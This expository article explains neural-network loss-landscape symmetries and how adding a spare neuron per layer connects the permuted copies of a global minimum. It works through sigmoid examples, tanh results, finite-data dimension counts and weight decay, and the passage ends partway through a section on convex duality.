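# Whether widening a neural network connects its global minima, and why that matters for training

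## Networks, loss and interchangeable neurons

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. A training algorithm measures how far the network's outputs are from the desired ones, a quantity called the loss, and changes the weights in small steps to reduce it. The loss is often pictured as the height of a landscape with one horizontal direction for every weight. Training then amounts to walking downhill, and the lowest points are the solutions.

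Most networks have many solutions, partly because the neurons within a layer have no natural order. Swapping two neurons, along with their weights, moves the network to a different point in the loss landscape without changing the function it computes. Şimşek, Ged and colleagues (2021) proved in *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* that adding one neuron to each hidden layer joins all these reordered copies of a solution into a single connected set, provided that the narrower network's solution is unique apart from reordering. It is harder to say how much this tells us about training, and doing so requires distinguishing several similar-sounding claims.

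### A two-layer network and its loss

The standard small example is a network with two layers of weights:

f(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x) + a₂σ(w₂·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)

Each term is one hidden neuron. Neuron i multiplies the input x by its input weights wᵢ, applies a fixed curved function σ (the activation function), multiplies the result by its output weight aᵢ, and adds it to the network's output. The width m is the number of hidden neurons. Deeper networks stack several such hidden layers.

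Consider a network with one input, two neurons and the sigmoid activation σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The first neuron has w₁ = 1 and a₁ = 2, and the second has w₂ = 3 and a₂ = −1, so the network computes f(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(3x). At the inputs 0, 1 and 2 it outputs 0.500, 0.510 and 0.764, rounded to three decimals. Suppose the training data are these three inputs, with the network's unrounded outputs as targets. The training loss, which is the average squared difference between outputs and targets, is then zero. The loss can't be negative, so these weights are a global minimum.

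Gradient descent is the basic training algorithm. It computes the slope of the loss with respect to every weight (the gradient), takes a small step in the steepest downhill direction, and repeats. It stalls wherever the gradient is zero, even if that point is not a global minimum. At a local minimum, the loss is lower than at any nearby point but may be lower still farther away. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others. The Hessian, the matrix of all second derivatives of the loss (four by four in the example), helps distinguish these cases. Its eigenvalues measure curvature. A negative eigenvalue means the loss falls in some direction, and a zero eigenvalue means there is a direction in which the loss is flat to second order.

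### Swapping two neurons

| Weight setting | w₁ | a₁ | w₂ | a₂ | Outputs at 0, 1, 2 | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 2 | 3 | −1 | 0.500, 0.510, 0.764 | 0 |
| Neurons swapped | 3 | −1 | 1 | 2 | 0.500, 0.510, 0.764 | 0 |
| Halfway between | 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.500, 0.881, 0.982 | 0.062 |

The swapped network adds the same two terms in the other order, so it agrees with the original at every input. This is the permutation symmetry. However, the two settings are about 5.1 units apart in the four-dimensional weight space, and the straight line between them does not stay within the set of solutions. At its midpoint, the two neurons are identical and the network computes σ(2x), which misses two of the three targets.

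The same trick works in any hidden layer of a deeper network. Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa (2022), in *Git Re-Basin*, express it with a permutation matrix P, which only reorders the entries of a vector. If the weights entering a layer are multiplied by P and the weights leaving it by P's transpose, the two matrices cancel, because the activation function acts on each neuron separately. No other property of the activation function matters, which is why *Exploring the Complexity of Deep Neural Networks through Functional Equivalence* (2023) treats permutation as the most basic equivalence between networks.

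A layer of r neurons can be ordered in r! = r × (r − 1) × … × 1 ways. Each hidden layer can be reordered independently of the others, so the counts multiply to r₁! × r₂! × … over all hidden layers. A network with one hidden layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 copies of each solution, and one with two such layers has about 1.3 × 10¹³. At width 64, one layer gives about 10⁸⁹ copies, more than the 10⁸² atoms that Ainsworth and colleagues take as an upper estimate for the observable universe. For three layers of 512 neurons they list 10³⁴⁹⁸, though the product is about 4 × 10³⁴⁹⁹. *Weight-space symmetry in deep networks gives rise to permutation saddles* (Brea, Simsek and colleagues, 2019) adds that the full count holds only if all neurons in a layer have distinct weights, because swapping two identical neurons leaves the network's weights unchanged.

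### Sign flips and rescaling

Some activation functions bring further symmetries. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, satisfies tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so reversing the sign of both the input and output weights of a tanh neuron has no effect on the network. A layer of r neurons therefore has 2ʳ × r! equivalent settings, or 8 for r = 2. For tanh networks with one hidden layer, there are nearly always no others. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, recalls Sussmann's 1992 theorem that swaps and sign flips generate every equivalent of an "irreducible" setting, meaning one whose function no narrower network could compute. Reducible settings, in which for instance two neurons share their input weights or one has output weight zero, have additional equivalents. They occupy zero volume in weight space, but a network has to use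 them when it is wider than its task requires.

The rectified linear unit, ReLU, outputs max(0, z). For any positive number c, max(0, cz) = c × max(0, z), so multiplying a ReLU neuron's input weights by c and dividing its output weight by c leaves the network's output unchanged. For example, a neuron with w = 1 and a = 2 contributes the same amount to the output as one with w = 4 and a = 0.5. Since c can vary smoothly, every ReLU solution belongs to a continuous family of solutions even without widening the network.

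*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) distinguishes discrete symmetries from continuous ones. A discrete symmetry such as permutation copies a minimum to other points in parameter space, while a continuous one extends each minimum into a connected set. Transformers, the networks behind current language models, have both kinds. Their attention heads can be reordered, and within a head the query weights can be multiplied by any invertible matrix if a matching change to the key weights cancels it.

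Continuous families of global minima can still be disconnected from one another. Eshima and Yamada (2026), in *Effects of width-dependent model hyperparameters and $\ell_2$-regularization on the loss landscape*, found every global minimum of a two-layer ReLU network with a scalar input, for data that require one neuron for the positive inputs and another for the negative ones. At width two, the global minima form exactly two connected pieces. The solutions within each piece are rescalings of one another, and the pieces differ in which neuron handles the positive inputs and which handles the negative ones. At width three or more, all the global minima form a single connected piece.

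### When the copies are isolated points

Copies of a solution can lie on a continuous curve in weight space, although the statement that extra width "connects discrete minima" implies that they are isolated points. In the sigmoid example, the network still fits the three training points if w₂ is raised from 3 to 4 and the other weights are adjusted to w₁ ≈ 0.947, a₁ ≈ 1.807 and a₂ ≈ −0.807. The function changes, however, and its output at 0.5 falls from 0.427 to 0.403. A curve of exact solutions connects the two settings, since fitting three targets with four weights leaves one degree of freedom.

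If the targets instead cover every possible input, that freedom disappears and only two solutions remain, the original and its swap. Şimşek and colleagues assume that the network has the minimal width r*, the fewest hidden neurons with which it can reach zero loss, and that its zero-loss solution is unique up to reordering. They also exclude ReLU because of its rescaling symmetry. The global minima are then exactly r*! isolated points or, in a deeper network, the product of such factorials, one for each hidden layer.

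Safran, Yehudai and Shamir (2020), in *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape*, proved that global minima are isolated in one setting. They studied networks of ReLU neurons with Gaussian inputs and all output weights fixed at 1, which removes the rescaling symmetry. The targets came from a second network of n neurons with orthogonal weight vectors of length one. A network of the same width n has exactly n! isolated global minima. Around each, the loss curves upward in every direction, and every eigenvalue of the Hessian is at least 1/4 − 1/(2π), about 0.09. A network with more than n neurons has infinitely many global minima.

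That design, in which one network learns to reproduce another, is called the teacher-student setup. The teacher supplies the targets, so the experimenter knows in advance that a zero-loss solution exists and how many neurons it needs. Sareen, Pedramfar and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Role of Symmetry in Optimizing Overparameterized Networks* that the setup loses little generality, since a wide enough network can represent any target function. This overstates the theorems they rely on, which guarantee arbitrarily close approximation but not exact equality at a finite width. The setup is excellent for controlled experiments, but it is a separate assumption that other data have a minimal solution that is unique up to reordering of its neurons.

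The word "overparameterised" has two meanings in this literature. Şimşek and colleagues use it for a network that is wider than its task requires, that is, wider than r*. Sareen and colleagues use it the same way and explain the difference between the two meanings. Cooper (2018), in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, uses it for a network with more weights than training examples. Cooper proved that with n weights, d examples and a smooth activation function, the weight settings with zero loss, if there are any, form a smooth surface of dimension n − d, possibly after an arbitrarily small change to the data. At each point on this surface, the Hessian has d positive eigenvalues and n − d zero eigenvalues.

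The sigmoid network with three training points is overparameterised in one sense but not the other. It has four weights for three examples, so it meets Cooper's definition, and the solutions near the original form a curve, of dimension 4 − 3 = 1. But it is no wider than necessary, because a single sigmoid neuron cannot fit these three points. The target at input 0 requires an output weight of 1, and the target at input 1 then requires an input weight of about 0.038. With these weights, the output at input 2 is 0.519 instead of the required 0.764. From here on, "overparameterised" means wider than r* unless stated otherwise.

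### Three claims about connection

A set of weight settings is connected if a continuous path leads from any member to any other without leaving the set. Nguyen (2019) uses this definition in *On Connected Sublevel Sets in Deep Learning*, as do Eshima and Yamada. The set differs from theorem to theorem.

The narrowest claim, that the reordered copies of one solution are connected, is false for the sigmoid example at width two, even with only three training points. Each input weight is a single number, so any continuous path from w₁ = 1, w₂ = 3 to the swapped setting must pass through a point where the two weights are equal. There the two neurons act as one, and one neuron cannot fit the data. The two orderings therefore lie on separate curves of solutions. Şimşek and colleagues prove that adding one neuron per layer connects the reordered copies.

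A broader claim is that all global minima are connected. This is a stronger claim because zero-loss settings can compute different functions, as with the pair of networks that differ at 0.5, and reordering neurons doesn't change the function a network computes. Şimşek and colleagues can extend the narrow claim to the broad one when the data cover the whole input space and the activation function meets a technical condition, because every zero-loss setting is then a widened version of the same minimal solution.

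The broadest claim is that every sublevel set of the loss is connected. A sublevel set contains all weight settings, minima or not, whose loss is at or below a chosen value. The global minima form the lowest nonempty sublevel set, so they are connected if all sublevel sets are. The converse does not hold. A landscape with one deep valley and one shallow valley has a single lowest point, which is trivially connected, but a descent that begins in the shallow valley still ends there. Nguyen proved that every sublevel set is connected for certain networks with a hidden layer whose width grows with the number of training examples, which is a much larger increase than one neuron.

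Summaries of the field tend to present these results together and omit their conditions. For example, *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports the one-neuron theorem without its uniqueness assumption, in the same paragraph as the sublevel-set results. None of the three claims guarantees that the path is straight, a point that *Permutation-Based Pre-trained Model Merging via Reciprocal Orthogonality* (2026) makes about both kinds of theorem. This matters when merging two trained networks by averaging their weights, because the average is the midpoint of the straight line between them.

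Each claim gives some reason to expect easier training. If the copies of a solution sit in separate valleys, the loss rises between them, and Brea and colleagues showed that a path from one copy to another that merges two neurons must cross a saddle point. Near a saddle the gradient is small and descent is slow, so connecting the copies might help by removing some of these saddles. However, gradient descent only has to find one copy, and a path from that copy to the others gives no further benefit.

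Whether all global minima are connected has more to do with which solution training ends with. Zero-loss networks can differ in how well they handle new inputs. If they form one connected set, the randomness in training might move the weights within it from a worse solution to a better one.

Connectedness of sublevel sets is the property most directly relevant to training, because it rules out valleys that trap gradient descent far above the minimum. But Nguyen warns that it does not ensure that gradient descent reaches a global minimum from every starting point. It guarantees that a path exists, though the path may be long and winding, and gradient descent uses only the local slope.

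## How one spare neuron joins the permuted copies of a solution

At width two, any path that exchanges the neurons of f(x) = 2σ(x) − σ(3x) passes through a setting where the two are equivalent to a single neuron. The best single sigmoid neuron for the three training targets has an input weight of about 0.56, an output weight of about 0.94 and a loss of 0.0039, so the loss on every such path reaches at least 0.0039. This is above zero but far below the loss of 0.062 at the midpoint of the straight line between the two orderings.

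### Merging two neurons

Brea and colleagues turned this kind of detour into a procedure for networks of any depth. They pick two neurons in one hidden layer and shrink the distance between their input weights in small steps. After each step, they hold the distance fixed and run gradient descent on everything else until the loss settles. Once the distance reaches zero, the two neurons have the same output for every input, so output weight can move from one to the other without changing what the network computes. They make the two neurons' output weights equal and call the result a permutation point. Swapping two identical neurons leaves all the weights unchanged, so the path can then follow the same steps in reverse with the neurons' roles exchanged, ending at the original solution with those two neurons swapped.

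At a permutation point the gradient is zero and the Hessian has at most one negative eigenvalue, so the point is either a local minimum or a saddle with a single downhill direction. Brea and colleagues followed such paths in networks trained on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The networks had two hidden layers of 10, 15, 20 or 25 neurons each. In most runs the loss rose steadily up to the permutation point, and in a few the path crossed a saddle earlier. The loss rose less in wider networks, and accuracy on the training images fell only marginally. However, they chose pairs of neurons with similar weights, and merging such pairs presumably raises the loss less than merging most others.

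They also proved that a single rise in the loss is enough to reach every reordering of the layer. Two merged neurons do one neuron's work, so one can transfer all its output weight to the other and become idle. Its input weights then have no effect on the network's output, so they can change until they match those of a third neuron. The idle neuron can then take over the third neuron's output weight, which leaves the third neuron idle instead. Repeating these steps produces any order of the layer without a further rise in the loss. The loss has to rise only to free the first neuron, so a network one neuron wider than its task requires, which already has a free neuron, can be reordered with no rise at all.

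### A swap at zero loss

Give the sigmoid example a third neuron with input weight −2 and output weight 0. The network still computes 2σ(x) − σ(3x), and two kinds of move leave that function alone:

- **Slide.** A neuron with output weight zero adds nothing, so its input weight can take any value.
- **Transfer.** If two neurons have the same input weight, only the sum of their output weights matters, so weight can pass from one to the other.

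Seven such moves exchange the two working neurons. Each table entry gives a neuron's input weight, then its output weight, at the end of the step.

| Step | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Function halfway through the step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | −2, 0 | – |
| Slide neuron 3 | 1, 2 | 3, −1 | 1, 0 | 2σ(x) − σ(3x) + 0·σ(−0.5x) |
| Transfer from 1 to 3 | 1, 0 | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | σ(x) − σ(3x) + σ(x) |
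| Slide neuron 1 | 3, 0 | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | 0·σ(2x) − σ(3x) + 2σ(x) |
| Transfer from 2 to 1 | 3, −1 | 3, 0 | 1, 2 | −0.5σ(3x) − 0.5σ(3x) + 2σ(x) |
| Slide neuron 2 | 3, −1 | 1, 0 | 1, 2 | −σ(3x) + 0·σ(2x) + 2σ(x) |
| Transfer from 3 to 2 | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | 1, 0 | −σ(3x) + σ(x) + σ(x) |
| Slide neuron 3 | 3, −1 | 1, 2 | −2, 0 | −σ(3x) + 2σ(x) + 0·σ(−0.5x) |

Every expression in the last column simplifies to 2σ(x) − σ(3x), and the network computes this same function at every other point of each step. Since the function never changes, the path has zero loss on any data that the original network fits, including data that cover every possible input.

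The route is about 17.1 units long, while the two endpoints are only 5.1 units apart. The straight line between them is as bad as it was at width two, with a loss of 0.062 at its midpoint.

The same moves can put a layer's neurons in any order, because any reordering is a sequence of swaps of two neurons. If 0 labels the idle neuron, we can swap neurons i and j by exchanging 0 with j, then 0 with i, then 0 with j again, as the table does for i = 2 and j = 1. Permuting k neurons in a cycle takes k + 1 exchanges with the idle neuron, so a cycle of three takes four.

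### The one-neuron theorem

Şimşek and colleagues start from a weight setting of width r in which all input weights differ and no output weight is zero. They then list the ways to reproduce its function at a larger width m. Each original neuron must appear at least once, and its copies' output weights must add up to the original's. Any remaining neurons are zero-type, meaning that each has an output weight of zero or belongs to a group that shares one input weight and whose output weights sum to zero. These arrangements, in every ordering of the neurons, make up the expansion manifold. They prove (Theorem 3.1) that this set is connected whenever m is greater than r, and that a path of finitely many straight segments joins any two of its points.

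For m = r + 1, the proof is the path in the table, written for general weights. For larger widths, the proof is by induction. From any point in the set, transfers within a group of copies or a cancelling group free at least one neuron. Setting aside one freed neuron leaves a network one neuron narrower, and the expansion manifold of that network is connected by the induction hypothesis.

Corollary 4.1 applies the theorem to a global minimum. If a network of width r* reaches zero loss, every wider network has a connected set of global minima containing all reorderings of that solution, each padded with idle neurons. The corollary assumes that a zero-loss solution exists at width r* and that it is unique up to reordering. The first assumption ensures that the loss is zero along the path, since the same construction starting from a poor solution would keep the loss constant at a positive value.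 The second ensures that the connected set includes every zero-loss solution of the narrow network, not only the reorderings of one.

Even with unlimited data, the smallest networks that fit a function may not all be reorderings of one another. Softplus, σ(z) = ln(1 + eᶻ), is a smooth version of ReLU that satisfies σ(z) − σ(−z) = z. Reversing the signs of all three input weights in σ(x) + σ(2x) + σ(−3x) changes the function by x + 2x − 3x = 0, so σ(−x) + σ(2x·(−1)) + σ(3x) is the same function. No softplus network of this form with two neurons can compute it, so the smallest width is three, where these two solutions are not reorderings of each other. A fourth neuron connects the six orderings of each solution, but the two sets of orderings remain disconnected from each other.

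Theiss, Saxe and colleagues (2026) show in *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* that such cases can arise in general. Minimal networks that compute the same function need not be related by any combination of reordering, sign flips and rescaling. Uniqueness is even harder to satisfy with a finite training set, as the curve of solutions in the three-point example illustrates.

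### The pieces and their number

The expansion manifold consists of flat pieces, each defined by which neurons are copies of each other and which are idle. With one spare neuron, there are two kinds of piece. On an idle piece, the spare neuron's output weights are zero and its input weights are free, so the piece has as many dimensions as the network has inputs. On a duplicate piece, two neurons have the same input weights and only the split of the output weights between them can vary, so the piece has as many dimensions as the network has outputs.

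In general, a piece has (m − r − j)·d_out + j·d_in dimensions, where d_in is the number of inputs, d_out the number of outputs and j the number of zero-type groups. The smallest possible dimension is (m − r) times the smaller of d_in and d_out. Sigmoid networks with one input and one output therefore have pieces that are lines when m = r + 1.

Şimşek and colleagues also count the pieces. Let k₁, …, k_r be the numbers of copies of the r original neurons, each at least 1, and let b₁ ≥ … ≥ b_j ≥ 1 be the sizes of the zero-type groups, where j may be zero. The k's and b's must add up to m. If cᵢ is the number of zero-type groups of size i, the count is

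T(r, m) = Σ m! / (k₁! … k_r! · b₁! … b_j! · c₁! c₂! …)

summed over all such choices. The factorials of the k's and b's appear because exchanging neurons with the same input weight doesn't produce a new piece. The c's appear because two zero-type groups of equal size are interchangeable.

| From width to width | Type of piece | Count |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 3 | One idle neuron | 3! = 6 |
| | One of the two neurons doubled | 2 × 3!/2! = 6 |
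| | **Total T(2, 3)** | **12** |
| 3 to 4 | One idle neuron | 4! = 24 |
| | One of the three neurons doubled | 3 × 4!/2! = 36 |
| | **Total T(3, 4)** | **60** |
| 2 to 4 | One neuron tripled | 2 × 4!/3! = 8 |
| | Both neurons doubled | 4!/(2!·2!) = 6 |
| | One neuron doubled, one idle | 2 × 4!/2! = 24 |
| | Two idle neurons | 4!/2! = 12 |
| | Two neurons that cancel each other | 4!/2! = 12 |
| | **Total T(2, 4)** | **62** |

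For one spare neuron, the formula reduces to (r + 1)! × (1 + r/2). A layer of 10 neurons has 3,628,800 isolated copies of its solution. Adding an eleventh neuron replaces them with 239,500,800 pieces that join to form one connected set.

In the sigmoid example at width three, the 12 pieces are infinite lines in a six-dimensional weight space. Each idle line meets duplicate lines at two points, where the idle neuron's input weight equals that of a working neuron (1 or 3). Each duplicate line meets idle lines at two points, where one of the two copies has output weight zero. Each line therefore crosses two others, and the segments between crossings form a closed ring with twelve sides. The two orderings with the spare neuron in third place lie on opposite sides of the ring. The path in the table follows one half of the ring, and the other half is an equally good path.

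This is why "manifold" is a loose word for the set. Strictly, a manifold looks like flat space around each of its points, as a curve or the surface of a ball does. Two crossing lines don't, because they form an X where they meet. The pieces can also differ in dimension. For a network with 784 inputs and 10 outputs, as for MNIST images, an idle piece has 784 dimensions and a duplicate piece has only 10.

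Bioli, Gonnella and colleagues (2026), in *Irreducible shallow tanh neural networks are a manifold*, point out that the literature has often used the word "manifold" without justification. They prove that the functions computed by tanh networks with one hidden layer of fixed width and no redundant neurons do form a smooth manifold. But this result concerns a space of functions, and it excludes redundant weight settings. Once the network has a spare neuron, only those settings can represent the solution.

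### Zero-loss settings outside the joined set

The path shows that the expansion manifold is connected. It doesn't show that every zero-loss setting lies on it. Şimşek and colleagues settle this in their Theorem 4.2 for networks with one hidden layer, under three conditions:

- The data cover the whole input space.
- The minimal solution is unique up to reordering.
- The activation function is infinitely differentiable with σ(0) ≠ 0, and infinitely many of its even derivatives and infinitely many of its odd derivatives are non-zero at 0.

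Every zero-loss setting of a wider network is then on the expansion manifold, and the global minima form one connected set.

The condition on derivatives comes from the proof. If a wide network and the minimal one agree at every input, we can subtract one from the other and combine all neurons that share an input weight. For a scalar input x, this leaves a sum A₁σ(W₁x) + … + A_Mσ(W_Mx) that is constant in x, with distinct non-zero W's. (Neurons with input weight zero only contribute to the constant.) The theorem holds if all the A's must be zero, because then the output weights of each original neuron's copies add up to that neuron's output weight, and the remaining neurons cancel.

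Taking the n-th derivative at x = 0 gives

σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) × (A₁W₁ⁿ + … + A_MW_Mⁿ) = 0.

Whenever σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) is nonzero, the bracket must be zero. For large n, the term with the largest |W| outgrows all the others, so its coefficient must be zero, and the same reasoning then applies to the next largest. The exception is a pair of neurons with input weights W and −W, whose terms grow at the same rate. If their coefficients are A and A′, even n give A + A′ = 0 and odd n give A − A′ = 0. To conclude that both coefficients are zero, the proof needs σ⁽ⁿ⁾(0) to be nonzero for infinitely many even n and infinitely many odd n. For several inputs, the proof applies the same argument along a line through the input space on which the neurons remain distinct.

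Common activation functions fail this test because a neuron and its mirror image combine into something simple.

| Activation | Identity | What a mirrored pair can produce |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | σ(z) + σ(−z) = 1 | A constant |
| Tanh | σ(z) + σ(−z) = 0 | Nothing, so a neuron can flip its signs |
| Softplus, ReLU, GELU, SiLU | σ(z) − σ(−z) = z | A linear function |
| Softplus(x) + α·sigmoid(γx), with α, γ > 0 | None of these | Nothing simpler than two neurons |

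Şimşek and colleagues built the function in the last row to meet the condition. Theiss and colleagues sort activations by the same principle, according to whether they are a constant plus an odd function, an even function plus a linear one, or neither. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) worked out which additional neurons can occur in a zero-loss network with these activations. Some have input weight zero and supply a constant, which another such neuron or a bias in the next layer must cancel. (A bias is a trainable constant that many networks add to a neuron's input or to the output.) Others form groups that together contribute a linear function, which can correct a neuron whose input weight has converged to the mirror image of the right one.

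Global minima outside the expansion manifold can be disconnected from it. For the ordinary sigmoid, 2σ(x) equals 2 − 2σ(−x), and a neuron with input weight 0 and output weight 4 supplies the constant 2. The three-neuron network 4σ(0·x) − 2σ(−x) − σ(3x) therefore computes the same function as 2σ(x) − σ(3x). It has no idle or duplicate neurons, so it is not on the expansion manifold. If the data cover every input, it is also an isolated point, because its input weights cannot move without changing the function and they determine the output weights. Here, one spare neuron joins all the reorderings of the minimal solution, as Corollary 4.1 guarantees, but not all the global minima.

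A second spare neuron, with input weight 1, fixes this. The output weights of the neurons with input weights 1, −1 and 0 can then move in a straight line from (0, −2, 4) to (2, 0, 0) without changing the function. The network ends at the original solution with two idle neurons.

These coincidences depend on the activation being exactly symmetric around zero. *Geometry and Local Recovery of Global Minima of Two-layer Neural Networks* (2023) defines a similar class of "generic" activations, which includes almost any sideways shift of a non-polynomial analytic activation. Shifting the sigmoid by 0.1 breaks its identity, because σ(0.1 + z) + σ(0.1 − z) is about 1.05 at z = 0 but approaches 1 for large z. Practical networks benefit little from such a shift, because a neuron's trainable bias can undo it.

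### All equivalent settings of a tanh network

However, biases make the mirror images easier to connect. Farrugia-Roberts studied tanh networks with one hidden layer and biases on each hidden neuron and the output. A neuron in such a network can be redundant in four ways: its output weight is zero, its input weight is zero, its input weight and bias equal those of another neuron, or they equal those of another neuron with both signs reversed.

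Farrugia-Roberts gives an algorithm that removes these redundancies one at a time, moving any remaining output weight to another neuron or to the output bias. It then flips signs until all remaining input weights are positive and sorts the neurons. Two weight settings compute the same function exactly when the algorithm reduces them to the same result. Running it backwards in every possible way describes all settings that compute a given function.

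If a parameter setting has at least one redundant neuron, paths made of straight segments connect all the settings equivalent to it. The proof uses the slide and transfer moves, with one addition for sign flips. Suppose one neuron contributes 2·tanh(x) and an idle neuron has input weight −1 and output weight 0. As the first neuron's output weight falls from 2 to 0, the second's falls from 0 to −2. Halfway through, the pair contributes tanh(x) − tanh(−x), which still equals 2·tanh(x).

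Unlike Theorem 4.2, this result covers every equivalent parameter setting for a standard activation, and it needs no separate uniqueness assumption because Sussmann's theorem guarantees uniqueness up to reordering and sign flips. If the data cover the whole input space, all global minima of such a network are connected as soon as it is one neuron wider than necessary.

This extends to the sigmoid. Bioli and colleagues use the identity σ(t) = (1 + tanh(t/2))/2 to convert a sigmoid network with biases into a tanh network by a linear change of the weights. A linear change keeps straight segments straight, so the connecting paths carry over to the sigmoid network. The point 4σ(0·x) − 2σ(−x) − σ(3x) is therefore isolated because its network has no output bias. An output bias could supply the constant 2 in place of the neuron 4σ(0·x), which would then be idle.

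The theorem of Şimşek and colleagues assumes an activation that is never zero. This excludes tanh, though Zhao and colleagues describe the theorem as a result about tanh networks. The slide and transfer moves still work for any activation, and Farrugia-Roberts treats tanh in full.

Farrugia-Roberts also shows that seven straight segments suffice to connect any two equivalent settings, however wide the network, if the function needs at most half of the available neurons. The redundant neurons can then replace all the others at once. The path first moves the output weight off the redundant neurons and slides them into place as copies of the working neurons. It then moves the output weight onto the copies in a single step, slides the freed neurons to the positions required by the target setting, and moves the weight back. Two final segments make the remaining adjustments.

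With only one idle neuron, the exchanges must happen one at a time. Swapping 50 separate pairs in a layer of 100 takes 150 exchanges and, by the method in the table, 301 segments. One spare neuron is enough to connect the copies, but the path between them can be long.

### Several hidden layers

In a deeper network, the two weight matrices on either side of a hidden layer behave like a two-layer network, so the slide and transfer moves work within each hidden layer separately. Each neuron has a vector of output weights, with one weight for each neuron in the next layer, and these all move together. Şimşek and colleagues use this to extend their theorem to deeper networks, under the same uniqueness assumption.

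Every hidden layer needs its own spare neuron. If a network with two hidden layers has an extra neuron only in the first, the set of solutions splits into r₂! disconnected parts, one for each ordering of the r₂ neurons in the second layer.

The number of pieces is the product of the counts for the individual layers, T(r₁, m₁) × T(r₂, m₂) × …, because any arrangement of one layer can occur with any arrangement of the others. A minimal network with three hidden layers of four neurons each has 24³ = 13,824 isolated copies of its solution. If every layer has five neurons instead, T(4, 5) = 360, and there are 360³ = 46,656,000 pieces, all connected to one another. If the third layer stays at four neurons, the pieces form 24 separate sets of 129,600 each.

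Copies of a neuron in a later layer need not have identical input weights. If an earlier layer contains two copies of a neuron, a later neuron receives the same signal whether it weights them by 2 and 0 or by 0.5 and 1.5. Şimşek and colleagues therefore treat input weights as equivalent when they produce the same neuron, and they widen the network from the last hidden layer to the first, which gives the largest joined set.

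For deeper networks, they prove connectedness but have no counterpart to Theorem 4.2, so there may be other zero-loss settings outside the joined set. Beyond the familiar symmetries, little is known about which weight settings compute the same function in ReLU networks with more than one hidden layer. *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks* (2026) gives a complete description for typical weight settings of three-layer ReLU networks with a bottleneck, along with an efficient algorithm for deciding whether two settings compute the same function.

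## How much width is needed with finite data and weight decay

Practical training departs from the assumptions of the one-neuron theorem in two ways that affect how much width is needed to connect the global minima. The training set is finite, which adds solutions, and most training runs penalise large weights, which removes solutions.

### Finite data and the dimension of the solution set

In the three-point sigmoid example, a network of width three has six weights and only three targets to fit. The solutions near the ring of twelve lines therefore fill a three-dimensional region of weight space, which contains the one-dimensional ring. Most networks in that region have no idle or duplicate neurons, and they compute functions that differ from 2σ(x) − σ(3x) but agree with it at the inputs 0, 1 and 2.

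As in the softplus example, a spare neuron does not necessarily connect two narrow solutions that compute different functions. The sigmoid fits with w₂ = 3 and w₂ = 4 lie on one curve, so the sets built from them are connected, but other datasets may have no such curve. Şimşek and colleagues point to a finite dataset on which overparameterised two-layer ReLU networks have discrete global minima.

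The dimension of the solution set is easier to establish than its connectedness. Cooper's theorem shows that if a network with one output, p weights and n training examples can reach zero loss, the weight settings that do so form a set of dimension p − n. With a million weights and 50,000 examples, the set would have dimension 950,000. With k outputs, each example imposes k constraints, so the dimension is p − kn.

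The proof treats the error on each of the n examples as a function of the weights. The loss is zero exactly where all n errors are zero. If the gradients of the errors are linearly independent there, the set of zero-loss weights has n fewer dimensions than the weight space. By Sard's theorem, almost every small shift of the targets makes the gradients independent at every point of zero loss.

To guarantee that solutions exist, Cooper assumes a last hidden layer at least n neurons wide and an activation that is zero for negative inputs and increasing for positive ones. The construction projects the training inputs onto a line at distinct points, then sets one neuron's threshold just before each point. The first neuron responds to every example, the second to all but the first, and so on. The output weights can then be chosen one at a time, each fitting the next example without changing the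 outputs for earlier ones.

However, the dimension is a local property. It is the number of directions in which one can leave a solution without raising the loss, and it does not determine where those directions lead. The solutions of the width-two sigmoid network form curves, as the count predicts, but its two orderings lie on separate curves. *Don't Stop Me Yet* (2026), which develops a method for sampling solutions, uses the same count of free directions. It defines the set of minima as a disjoint union with one piece for each basin of attraction, the region from which descent leads to a particular minimum.

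### Weight decay

Weight decay adds a penalty of (β/2) × (the sum of all squared weights) to the loss, where β > 0 sets the penalty's strength. The global minima are the lowest points of this penalised loss. They usually don't fit the data exactly, because shrinking the weights slightly from an exact fit reduces the penalty more than it increases the error on the data.

Weight decay removes the freedom to rescale ReLU neurons without changing the loss. Neurons with input and output weights (w, a) = (1, 2), (4, 0.5) and (√2, √2) all contribute the same amount to the output, but their squared weights add up to 5, 16.25 and 4. For a given product, w² + a² is smallest when the two weights have equal size, so only the balanced neuron in each continuous family of rescaled neurons can appear in a global minimum.

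The penalty also rules out the slide move. An idle neuron with non-zero input weights adds to the penalty without contributing to the output, so at a global minimum all weights of an idle neuron are zero. In a ReLU network, a neuron with weights w and a can instead transfer a share s of its output to an idle neuron. Its own weights become √(1 − s)·w and √(1 − s)·a, and the idle neuron's become √s·w and √s·a. The two neurons then contribute 1 − s and s times the original output and incur the same fractions of the original penalty, so the penalised loss stays constant as s goes from 0 to 1 and the neuron moves to the idle neuron's position.

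### The convex problem behind the staircase

Kim, Mishkin and Pilanci (2024), in *Exploring the Loss Landscape of Regularized Neural Networks via Convex Duality*, studied two-layer ReLU networks with one output and weight decay. They found that the global minima become connected in several steps as the width grows, which they call the staircase of connectivity. Their proof replaces the training problem with a convex one, where every point on the line segment between two solutions is also a solution.

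Each ReLU neuron is active on some training examples and outputs zero on the rest, so there are finitely many activation patterns. Among neurons with the same pattern, the outputs on the training data depend linearly on the input weights w. At a global minimum, the penalty on a balanced neuron with output weight a is β × |a| × the length of w. The neuron's penalty and its contribution to the network's output therefore depend only on the vector u = |a|w and the sign of a.

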